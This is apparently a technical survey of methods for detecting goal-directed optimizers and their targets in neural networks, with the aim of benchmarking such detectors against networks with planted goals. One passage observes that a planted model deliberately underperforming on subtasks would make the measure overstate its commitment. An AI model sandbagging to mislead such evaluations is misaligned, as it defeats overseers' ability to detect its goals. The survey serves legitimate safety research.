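MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, the windy grid in which an agent must get past a cliff. The reward is +10 on a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere, and with probability 0.3 the wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended. For the unknown-utility version, they searched over utility functions that depend on the agent's square, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The scores are totals over a whole episode, so they are much larger than the mouse's.

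One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored the optimal policy for each size. The error ranges are two standard deviations over several runs.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The one-square row illustrates that the search gives only a lower bound. The environment's reward depends only on the agent's square, so the search should be able to find a very similar reward function and score close to 37.8, but its score was about 3.5 nats lower.

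MacDermott and colleagues say that known-utility MEG fell as the task became easier, because doing well on an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. But their table shows MEG rising from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal region grows from three squares to four, which the text doesn't mention. The calculation has no random element, so the rise isn't sampling noise. A larger region increases the reward of both a careless policy and the best policy, so MEG need not fall with each increase in size.

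The unknown-utility score stayed high throughout. The optimal policy heads for the nearest part of the goal region, so a utility function that rewards only the squares in that part predicts the policy better than the real reward does. A detector that reports the best-fitting utility would therefore identify a narrower target than the one the agent was optimising.

In the other experiment, a policy took a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.

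| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both columns shrink towards zero, as predicted in the paper. At ε = 0.1, the known-utility score is only 2.4, about 6% of the optimal policy's 37.8, while the unknown-utility score keeps about three quarters of its value. The known-utility score probably drops so far because of the assumption that agents rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of utility. A policy with random slips is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour, and no value of β produces that behaviour.

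An invented example shows how this can lead to the wrong target. Suppose a planner faces two kinds of trial equally often. The cheese is worth 10 in one and 1 in the other, and the planner picks the wrong action 10% of the time in both. For its true utility function, the best β is about 0.26, which predicts mistakes in 7% of the large-cheese trials and 43% of the small-cheese ones, and MEG is 0.23. A utility function that assigns both cheeses the same value predicts mistakes in 10% of both kinds of trial and scores 0.37, so a search over both functions would pick the wrong one. The builder of a noisy planner should therefore check the score of the planted target as well as the function the search finds.

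### Running MEG on a network

The experimenter first chooses which of the network's outputs count as decisions and which variables count as targets. The targets must exclude the network's own actions, because any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed towards doing whatever it does. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little.

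The calculation also needs the network's action probabilities. If the network outputs them directly, the calculation in the corridor is exact. Otherwise the experimenter has to run trials and average the log scores. MacDermott and colleagues call this average an unbiased estimate of MEG, which is true if the prediction is fixed beforehand. If the experimenter fits β to the same trials, the fit also captures chance variation, and the estimate is too high on average. For example, a network that tosses a fair coin has an MEG of 0, but fitting and scoring on the same 20 trials gives an average estimate of about 0.026. This is nearly a third of 0.08, the true score of the noisy P that picks the better action 70% of the time. A neural-network utility function can fit chance variation much more closely than β alone can. Fitting on half of the trials and scoring on the rest removes this upward bias.

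The fitting follows the procedures above. The experimenter should record the final score, the sign of β, and the shape of the best utility function. The shape suggests which outcomes the network's behavior is directed at, and the sign of β suggests whether the network pursues or avoids them.

Scores from tasks of different sizes must be adjusted before they can be compared. The natural adjustment is to divide by the maximum, the sum of log |D| over all decisions, which gives the clumsy mouse 0.19 / 0.69 = 0.28. This maximum is too high if some decisions make no difference. Suppose all four landing tables occur equally often in the corridor. When both actions lead to the same cell, no utility function of the outcome can predict the choice, so even a perfect planner averages only 0.35 nats. Dividing by the score of an optimal policy for the same utility gives P a score of 1. In the paper's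 version of a Markov decision process, utility depends on the current state, so the final action cannot affect utility and should also be left out of the maximum.

Finally, the experimenter changes the environment and repeats the measurement. In the corridor, the obvious change is to the landing table. MacDermott and colleagues say the main drawback of MEG is that it gives no guarantee outside the tested conditions, and they leave a version that covers interventions to future work.

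### The corridor results

The scores below can be calculated by hand from the definitions of the four networks. They are in nats, with a maximum of 0.69. The cheese utility is 1 for landing on the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the position utility is 1 for landing left and 0 for landing right.

| Landing tables used | Goal | P | Q | R | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
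| Normal | position | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reversed | cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Reversed | position | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both, equally often | cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, equally often | position | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, equally often | any utility over S and X | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, equally often | any utility over table, S and X | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

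Under the normal table alone, reflex R scores as highly as planner P, and constant K as highly as Q. So with a single set of conditions, MEG can't rule out the online critic's example of a rock that happens to be the right size to seal a bottle.

Testing under the reversed table alone is no better, because MEG has no sign. R misses the cheese every time, which is as improbable by chance as reaching it every time, so it scores 0.69 again. With the sign correction, R would score +0.69 under the normal table and −0.69 under the reversed one, which would show that it doesn't adapt to the table.

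Mixing the two tables gives the right answer without correction. R reaches the cheese in half the trials, as a uniform guesser does, so it scores 0. K lands left half the time and also scores 0. P and Q keep their full scores, each for its own target. If the experimenter doesn't know the targets, searching over all utility functions of S (the cheese's side) and X (the landing cell) gives the same result, and the best-fitting function identifies the target. For P, that function gives the highest utility to landing on the cheese's side, and for Q, to landing left. The agent-discovery algorithm needed a "no cheese" input to separate P from Q.

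R's score depends on how often the reversed table appears. If it appears in a tenth of the trials, R still reaches the cheese 90% of the time and scores 0.37. If it appears in a quarter of them, R scores 0.13. P scores 0.69 however often it appears.

Adding the landing table to the targets gives all four networks the same score, 0.69. The utility function can then depend on the table as well as S and X, so it can reward R for landing wherever the action named after the cheese's side leads. The action can be inferred from the table and the landing cell, so this amounts to putting the network's own actions back among the targets. The experimenter still has to decide whether the table belongs among the targets and how often each version of it appears.

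The echo network, the non-planner that always lands left under the normal and reversed tables, scores 0.69 for position, the same as Q. Adding the "always left" and "always right" tables doesn't separate them. Q chooses at random under those tables and the echo network doesn't, but neither can affect where it lands, and MEG for a given goal depends only on how much utility a network gets. The no-effect test in Kenton and colleagues' algorithm does reject the echo network.

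### Other limits

MacDermott and colleagues stress that MEG requires access to the environment. The experimenter has to run policies other than the network's own and measure what happens, so a recording of past behaviour isn't enough. However, MEG doesn't require an explicit causal graph, and hidden common causes don't distort the result. They also warn that the computation may become intractable in large problems. Their experiments used a 40-square grid and ran on a laptop, whereas a network that plays a game from screen images can encounter far more states than soft value iteration could visit. The algorithms also assume that the system sees the full state, so they don't cover a mouse that can only smell which way the cheese lies, although the definition of MEG does.

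The score also depends on how finely the experimenter records actions and outcomes. A planner that always picks the best of ten actions can score up to log 10, or 2.30 nats, but at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, if the experimenter records only whether it went left or right. The score may also be misleadingly low if the experimenter doesn't measure the variable that the network optimizes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a system has no goal.

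Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores. If they differ only in their first move, they may spend the rest of the episode in different parts of the environment, and MEG averages over the situations each policy meets. So the planner with the secret 20-digit code gets the same score as K unless the code turns up in the trials. MacDermott and colleagues think that working out the algorithm inside a network might one day give more reliable answers under changed conditions, and they hope to apply MEG to a network's hidden activity as well as its behaviour.

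## Other measures to run on the same networks

Under the normal table, MEG scores reflex R as high as planner P. "It plays the cheese's side" explains R at least as well as "it wants the cheese", but MEG compares a goal only with a uniform guess, not with the other explanation. The method in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) is based entirely on comparing these two kinds of explanation.

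### Goals against reflex rules

Orseau and colleagues sort explanations into two pools. Each member of the agent pool has a goal and takes a best action for it, apart from a fixed share of mistakes. Each member of the device pool is a reflex rule, which picks the next action from what the system has just seen and done. A pool gives the observed actions a probability, averaged over its members. If the pools start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

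P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the agent pool's probability and M_d the device pool's.

The averaging keeps the comparison fair. A large device pool always contains some rule that reproduces the behaviour exactly, but that rule is one of very many, so it contributes little to the average.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device reacts to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and to its own last move (four), which gives 24 contexts and 4^24, or over 10^14, deterministic rules. The agent pool has only four goals, one for each balloon. The table gives each pool's negative log likelihood, using natural logarithms, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

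| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Circling and wall-following come out as devices, and the two trips to a balloon as agents, including the clumsy one. Random movement suits neither pool, though the device pool wins with a probability of 0.92. (For wall-following, the paper prints 17.24 as the negative logarithm of the agent's final probability, where the two likelihoods imply about 25.5. The verdict is the same.)

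Two of these results depend heavily on what the pools contain. The agent pool has no goal of avoiding walls, so the experiment never tests whether the wall-follower can be described as an agent with that goal. The goal-switcher counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. An agent pool limited to one goal per trajectory scores 92.14, far worse than the device pool. A builder who plants a planner whose target changes partway through should therefore expect any version that assumes a single goal to miss it.

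The verdicts for the corridor can be worked out by hand from the same formulas. In this example, the agent pool contains two goals, landing on the cheese and landing left, and the device pool contains every rule that responds to the cheese's side and the landing table. P reaches the cheese in all 20 trials under the normal table, with the cheese ten times on each side. Averaged over all mistake rates from 0 to 1, the cheese goal gives T perfect trials a probability of 1/(T + 1), here 1/21. The other goal fits half the trials and adds almost nothing, so the agent pool averages about 1/42. In the device pool, the response to each side is fitted separately, which gives 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The probability that P is an agent is then 121 / (121 + 42) = 0.74.

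R behaves identically and also gets 0.74, which is a false positive. K gets the same false positive from the goal of landing left. More data makes this worse, with 200 trials raising the figure to 0.96. The goal explanation scores higher because it needs only one mistake rate for both sides of the corridor. If the device pool also contained the rule "play the cheese's side" with a single mistake rate, the result would be close to even. Orseau and colleagues describe a thermostat similarly. It sits on the border between device and agent because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

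Mixing the normal and reversed tables separates P and Q from R and K. With five trials for each combination of cheese side and table, P and Q score 0.97, while R and K, which meet either goal only half the time, fall to about 0.0003.

The method can even tell Q from the echo network, the single-connection control that MEG cannot distinguish from Q, if the tests include the tables under which both actions lead to the same cell. A planner should choose at random in those cases, but the echo network always makes the same choice, which a simple reflex rule explains. With five trials for each of the eight inputs, and tied actions scored as equally likely, the echo network's probability of being an agent is about 0.04. Q's is above 0.99 if its random choices split three to two on each tied input. Like the agent-discovery algorithm, the method would miss the version of Q that breaks ties by the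 name of the cell.

Orseau and colleagues would not count all of these as errors. They say it is very natural to describe the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as an agent even when it runs without tree search, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. An answer key based on internal structure counts a purely reactive network as a control, so the method and the key give different answers by design.

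The device pool can also be too rich. If it held every computable program, weighted by length, it would include programs consisting of a general planner and a goal. No agent could then beat the device pool by more than the length of the planner's description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take long to run, which counts against devices that plan. They then have to handicap agents too, since otherwise everything might look like an agent.

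Their model of mistakes suits some planted networks better than MEG's does. For example, the invented planner errs 10% of the time whether the cheese is worth 10 or 1, and MEG scored the true utility function below one that valued both cheeses equally. A fixed mistake rate at least gives the two functions the same score, because the best action is the same under each.

### Classifiers trained on labelled policies

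Someone has to write the two pools by hand, and the verdict depends on how well they do it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead train a classifier on policies made in different ways. One kind of policy is filled in at random. Another is optimal, or nearly so, for a reward function with a random value on every state or transition. A third is optimal for a sparse reward function, which rewards only a few of them. Goal-directedness is a ratio:

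G(π) = P(π | optimised) / P(π | random)

Nobody can compute this ratio directly, because that would require listing all reward functions. But if the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy and outputs a probability p that a policy was optimised, then by Bayes' rule the ratio equals p / (1 − p).

One experiment used 10,000 randomly generated Markov decision processes with 10 states and 4 actions, in which some action always left the system in its current state. Half had policies optimised for sampled rewards, and the other half had random policies. The best feature for telling the two groups apart was how often a policy stayed put, followed by the number of states it kept within reach and how long it took to settle into a loop. Optimised policies stayed put less and kept more states within reach. Combining the features added only 1 to 4 percentage points of accuracy,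 and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression. Neither could tell sparse rewards from dense ones using the same features.

These labels are a kind of planting, because they record how each policy came about and not how it looks to an observer. But Xu and Rivera's labels identify policies produced by optimisation, not policies that contain an optimizer. An optimised policy in this experiment is a list of ten actions computed by a separate solver, so under the corridor's answer key it is a lookup table and therefore a control. Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap is similar, since an optimizer produced it but it does no optimizing itself. The classifier learns to recognise traces of optimisation, which can also appear where there is no planner.

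In the corridor the ratio can be calculated exactly. Under the normal and reversed tables together, a deterministic policy picks an action for each of four inputs, so there are 16 policies and a random draw picks each with probability 1/16. If each combination of cheese side and landing cell gets a random reward, the best policy depends only on which cell is better for each cheese side. That leaves four candidates, each optimal with probability 1/4. P and Q are among them, so their ratio is 4, while R and K are never optimal, so their ratio is 0. The table compares these ratios with the corresponding results for Orseau and colleagues' method. All of the figures are hand calculations.

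| Network | Probability of agent, normal table | Probability of agent, both tables | Ratio G, normal table | Ratio G, both tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1 | 4 |
| R | 0.74 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0 |
| K | 0.74 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0 |

Under the normal table alone, each of the four possible policies is optimal for exactly a quarter of the random rewards, so G is 1 for every network. This is a better answer than 0.74, because these trials contain no evidence either way. If the reward may also depend on the landing table, all 16 policies become equally likely and G is 1 again, even with both tables in use. MEG also stops discriminating at that point. Xu and Rivera ran into this problem in decision processes with random transition probabilities. The optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread almost evenly, with the most common appearing one to three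 times, which leaves a classifier little to learn.

Those calculations assume a perfect classifier, but a trained one may learn to detect something other than what was intended. In a simulated taxi game, Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, then trained a set of 40 classifiers to tell them apart. When they changed 70 to 80 actions in some policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings barely changed. They then replaced every action with its neighbour in the game's numbered list, which ruins the driving but still leaves the taxi stationary wherever it was before. The ratings did not change. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something like how often a policy stays put. A detector trained on planted networks could similarly learn to recognise a builder's habits rather than the optimizer.

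They also tried a language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained copies of it on school mathematics problems, correcting either every token of the answer (a token is a word or part of one) or only one or ten tokens chosen at random, as rough counterparts of dense and sparse rewards. They then applied a classifier to the activations of copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It ranked them in the expected order, from one-token models as the most sparse to every-token models as the least. This is evidence that a training method leaves a detectable trace in a model's activations, but they didn't test whether a sparse signal plants a goal. A student network that learned to plan by copying all of P's answers would have had a dense signal, so this detector would probably give it a low sparsity rating and miss it.

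### Weak planning or a missing goal

All the measures so far look at what a network does, and a network can do badly for two quite different reasons. It may plan poorly, or it may not much care about the outcome. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates these by asking how much of its ability a model uses on the task it has been given:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

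A value of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, even if that is not very well.

The researchers estimated the full-ability score from subtasks. In one task, a model builds the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The subtask is to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded each model's errors on the subtask, added them to the true heights in 10,000 simulated rounds, and picked the two blocks that then looked tallest. The average height of the resulting towers is what the model could have achieved if it had estimated heights as accurately as it did on the subtask. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant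 passage from Wikipedia would appear.

All eight models tested in spring 2025 measured blocks fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it remarked that it should probably take more readings. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the design, so their goal-directedness (GD) scores were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the GD scores closest to 1. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not up to its estimated ability. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking now matters less than the method and the finding that models kept roughly the same order from task to task.

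Two hypothetical planners illustrate what the method adds. Both reach the cheese in 70% of trials. The first always follows its prediction of where the actions land, but that prediction is right only 70% of the time. The second always predicts correctly, but in 60% of trials it ignores the prediction and chooses by coin toss. MEG is 0.08 for both. GD is (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) = 1 for the first and (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 for the second.

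To get those numbers, the experimenter has to measure the quality of the predictions separately. The experimenter can ask a language model for its predictions, but the corridor networks have no output for them, so the builder would have to add one or read the hidden units.

A planted model that deliberately does badly on the subtasks lowers its own ceiling, so GD makes it look more committed than it is. GD relies on the opposite assumption, that models try at least as hard on a short subtask as on a long job. It also covers only the goal in the prompt, so Q would score 0 if told to get the cheese, and that score would not reveal its real target. If R's ceiling is taken to be perfect success, R scores 1 under the normal table and −1 under the reversed one, so R can be detected only with the reversed table.

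### Moves that are right on the network's own map

A network may also fail because it is wrong about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests for this by reading the agent's beliefs from its activations and judging its moves against those beliefs. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, must reach a goal square in a grid, which it sees in full as text. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and vary in how many walls they have.

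The researchers trained probes to identify whether the model's activations represented each grid cell as a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. A small neural network probe was right for about 70% of cells. Linear probes were right for only 20% to 39%, according to the figures on the conference poster, so the activations contain the information but not in a simple form. The resulting maps nearly always mark the true goal square as a goal, but they also mark several squares around it. In the largest grids, the square rated most likely to be the goal was still less than two steps from the true one on average.

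For each move, the researchers then worked out the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many apparent failures come from a faulty picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That figure should be compared with a baseline that depends on the walls. In an open 11 by 11 grid, a given move is right for about 45% of random placements of agent and goal, compared with about 25% in a maze with a single route. The reported share ranges from 88.4% in grids with few walls to 37.4% in full mazes, so the evidence is strong where there are few walls and much weaker in mazes.

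A second reason for caution is that, across all moves, the model's actions agreed with the decoded maps less often than with the true grid in nearly every condition. The researchers attributed this to reducing each blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions, agreement rose above that for the true grid. But a longer list of positions makes more moves count as correct whatever the model believes, which accounts for some of the rise.

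When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. A detector that lists keys as a goal here would not be entirely wrong, even though the task didn't ask for them. The researchers also trained probes to predict the model's coming moves from its activations. Just before the model wrote down its choice, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly only a few per cent of the time, against 0.1% by chance.

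A probe can find the information a planner would use in a network that doesn't plan. If a builder makes a lookup table for the corridor with one hidden unit for each of the eight inputs, a linear probe on those units can decode the answer to any yes-or-no question about the input, including "would playing left reach the cheese?" P's hidden units compute that same answer, but the table never uses it. To rule this out, the experimenter has to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes to match. This test gave only a weak result on GPT-OSS-20B. Replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere changed the model's moves only when the researchers did it at every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They list the causal link to behaviour as an open problem.

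### The Sokoban network

That link is much firmer in the Sokoban network, which is small (1.28 million weights) and whose internal layout matches the board. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a representation of the network's plan that predicts moves about 50 steps ahead. It also reports that the network walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. A benefit from extra time doesn't by itself prove planning, because a network might use the time to analyse the position more thoroughly without comparing plans.

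*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further by locating the plan. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a small map of the board, and the researchers classified 59 of them as holding parts of planned paths. Erasing what those 59 had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not by itself explain the difference. The researchers also tried to force a different move by editing the plan. Edits to the channels for box movements worked in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% for edits made with earlier probes. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

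The network's target differed slightly from its reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so shorter solutions earned more, but the plan's internal scores do not include its length. The network usually takes the shorter path because it builds paths outwards a few squares at a time, and the shorter one usually connects first. The researchers could use this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

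A behavioural measure would go wrong on this network. A utility function with a small penalty for each step would predict the network's moves well, so MEG or Orseau and colleagues' agent pool would probably attribute to it the goal of solving the level quickly. The network's behaviour favours short paths, but no part of the network scores paths by length. Anyone who uses this network as a test case has to decide beforehand whether "solve the level quickly" counts as a correct answer.

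In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they aim to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They suggest the network they studied as a test case for automating this kind of analysis. It suits that purpose, but it favors methods that expect a plan laid out square by square. A planner inside a language model need not arrange its plan as a map, and even in this network the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels.

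### Toy rewards and utilities over hidden states

Before the Sokoban work, one of the same researchers tried something very close to a planted optimizer. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) describes embedding rewards in toy networks and testing whether interpretability probes could recover them. His working guess was that a planning network holds candidate plans together with an evaluation of each. It was very easy to find how the toy networks planned, so he came to regard them as unrealistic and turned to a network that had learned to plan by itself. The talk gives no success rates, so it can't serve as a benchmark, but it is a reason for caution about tests on networks with planted rewards. P would be just as easy, because its four hidden units are the evaluations of two candidate actions and almost any probe would find them.

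MacDermott and colleagues propose keeping MEG's calculation the same but letting the utility function take the network's hidden states as input. This could detect a target that nobody thought to measure, because the network's activations may well represent it. They have not published a test, but the corridor gives some idea of what to expect.

The hidden units in a corridor network are computed before the action, so the action cannot change them, and a utility function of those units alone scores 0 for every network. Adding the landing cell X to the utility function's inputs fixes this. Under the normal and reversed tables, exactly one of P's four hidden units is active for each combination of cheese side and table. A utility function of the units and X can therefore reward P for landing wherever it lands, which gives P a score of 0.69. Q also scores 0.69. R represents only the cheese's side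 internally and K represents nothing, so both score 0. All four scores match the answer key.

R can be rebuilt as a lookup table with one hidden unit for each input. It behaves exactly as before, but its hidden units now indicate which table is in force. The utility function can use this to change the supposed target whenever the table changes, and the rebuilt R scores 0.69. The score therefore depends on how the builder wired a reflex, and a measure of goal-directedness ought to ignore that sort of detail. It might help to penalise complicated utility functions, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as a general defence against goals that merely fit the behaviour. But in the corridor, "land on the cheese" is only a little simpler than "land wherever the action named after the cheese's side leads".

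A network with memory raises the same difficulty in another form. In the Sokoban network, each move changes the board, which changes the next hidden state, so MEG over hidden states alone could be above 0. But the path channels encode the network's upcoming moves, so a utility function over those channels is close to a goal of doing whatever the network was going to do. MEG normally excludes such empty goals.

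## Scoring the detectors

Both methods gave right answers on the corridor networks in some set-ups and wrong ones in others. A single overall score would hide which part of an answer was wrong. For example, a detector might correctly report a planner in P but wrongly give its target as the left cell. It is better to score separately whether the detector correctly identifies the presence of an optimizer, its decision variable, and its target.

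### Is there an optimizer?

The hit rate is the share of planted networks in which the detector reports an optimizer, and the false-positive rate is the share of controls in which it does. A yes-or-no detector has one value of each, but MEG gives a score, so its rates depend on the threshold the experimenter sets for reporting an optimizer.

Suppose the experimenter tests P, Q, the noisy P that picks the better action 70% of the time, and the controls R and K. The reversed table comes up in a tenth of the trials, and each network gets the higher of its MEG scores for two goals, reaching the cheese and landing left. By hand calculation, P and Q score 0.69, R and K score 0.37, and the noisy P scores 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three planners and neither control. Lowering it to 0.2 flags both controls as well, but still misses the noisy P. Only a threshold below 0.08 flags all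 three planners, and it also flags both controls.

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen planted network outscores a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half. Here the planted network outscores the control in four of the six possible pairings, so the area is 0.67, while guessing would give 0.5. If the two tables come up equally often, R and K drop to 0 and the area rises to 1, although neither the networks nor the measure has changed. Because the area averages over thresholds that nobody would use, the experimenter should also report the hit rate at one false-positive rate chosen in advance.

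The agent-discovery algorithm gives a single point on this plot. An experimenter can trace a curve for it by tightening or loosening the statistical test that decides whether a policy has changed.

Pooling results from strong and weak planners can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested an agent that chose optimal moves less often when the grids were larger and had more walls, even though the goal in the prompt stayed the same. A detector could score a hit on the small grids and a miss on the large ones with the same agent, so reporting hit rates separately for each level of agent success is more informative.

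### Which variable is the decision?

Precision is the share of the detector's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the true decisions that it labels. A detector that calls every variable a decision has perfect recall and poor precision. The weaker guarantee that Kenton and colleagues give for their algorithm covers only recall, since it allows the algorithm to label variables that are not decisions. The counts should include the controls, where any label is an error.

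With the landing table as the only mechanism, agent discovery labels the action D as the decision in P and Q and labels nothing in R and K, so its precision and recall for decisions are both 1. For utilities they are both 1/2, because it labels the landing cell as the utility in both planners. That is right for Q, but P's utility is getting the cheese.

MEG requires the experimenter to choose which variable to test as the decision. Suppose the experimenter tests each variable of P's corridor in turn, with the normal and reversed tables equally frequent and "gets the cheese" as the target. The action scores 0.69, as it should. The cheese's side scores 0, because P gets the cheese wherever it lies. But the landing cell also scores 0.69. P has already picked the action that leads to the cheese, so the landing table always puts P in the right cell, and the goal of getting the cheese predicts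 the landing cell perfectly. MEG then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2. Testing only the network's own outputs removes the error, but then the experimenter has already identified the decision without MEG.

### What is the target?

For the target, the experimenter lists candidate utility functions, including the planted one, and scores the network on each. The important results are the true target's rank and its margin, which is its score minus the best rival's. Both depend on the candidate list, so they mean little without it. When both tables are equally frequent, P scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for landing left, so the true target ranks first with a margin of 0.69. If the list also includes a candidate that rewards reaching the cheese only when it is on the left, P scores 0.35 for that candidate, and the margin halves although the network is the same.

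Utility functions that differ only in scale or by an added constant should count as one candidate, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG gives them identical scores. Otherwise, five rescaled copies of the cheese goal could fill the top five places in the ranking. Rescaling every candidate so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1 removes these duplicates. A goal and its opposite also get the same score, and the sign of the rationality parameter shows which one the network pursues.

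Some candidates still tie after the rescaling. A utility function that adds a bonus whenever the cheese is on the left ties with the plain cheese goal, because no action can affect the bonus. P also makes no mistakes, so a function that values the left-hand cheese ten times as highly as the right-hand one predicts its choices just as well. Such candidates should share a rank unless the experimenter finds a test that separates them.

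*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a more general version of the problem by asking how anyone would distinguish a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin. The paper questions whether people can define goals precisely enough outside toy examples. The builder of a hand-written planner can read the exact function off the weights. But the objection seems right for a language model trained to have an objective, so the answer key should state beforehand which finer or coarser versions of the target will count as correct.

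The same scoring applies to the CliffWorld results, because MacDermott and colleagues knew the reward each policy was optimal for. That reward ranked first only when there was one goal square. With two, three and four goal squares, the function the search found scored higher than it by 10.7, 16.8 and 16.5 nats.

### Rules to settle before the test

Choosing thresholds, target variables and mechanism labels on the test networks makes any detector look good. It is safer to choose them on one set of planted optimizers and test on a set made by another method, for example by tuning on hand-written planners and testing on trained ones. Xu and Rivera did something similar when they tested their language-model classifier on a second set of mathematics problems, where its accuracy was above 70% for the copies that had learned from every token.

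The tester should not know which networks contain planted optimizers, or how many do. The builder can shuffle the files, remove their names, and hand them over with only the environment. The tester then writes down the set-up before opening the first file, and the builder reveals the key only after receiving all the verdicts.

Some runs produce no usable verdict and need their own column. The graph-building algorithm of Kenton and colleagues stops with an error when the experiments do not fit its assumptions. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* can exceed 1, and when it does, the experimenter has misjudged what the agent was capable of. MEG is 0 whenever no action makes a difference, but then 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out. Recording such a 0 as "no optimizer" would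 count an uninformative test as a miss.

Each detector's score should appear alongside the amount of computation it needed. For the corridor, the measure is the number of distinct inputs the tester had to try, and for a method that retrains the network, it is the number of training runs. A detector that gets one more network right but needs a thousand times as much computation may not be the better one.

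Finally, the tester should repeat everything with new random seeds for training the networks and for any random step in the detector. Running one training recipe with ten seeds shows how stable a verdict is, but little about how the detector would do on a different kind of planner. It is also useful to repeat the test with changes that ought to make no difference. The language-model agent in the grid world performed about equally well when the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed its grids, or swapped start and goal, so if a detector's verdict changed under the same treatment, the detector would be at fault.

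### The corridor tally

The table below applies these scores to the four corridor networks. Its entries come from the hand calculations for the two methods, not from experiments. A MEG score above 0.35 nats, half the maximum, counts as an alarm. "Two targets" means the cheese and landing left, and "every variable" means any utility function of the landing table, the cheese's side and the landing cell. "Mixed" means the normal and reversed tables each occur half the time.

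| Set-up | Planners found, right target | Found, wrong target | Not found | False positives | Inputs tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, landing table as mechanism | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 8 |
| Discovery, no input as mechanism | 0 of 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 2 | 8 |
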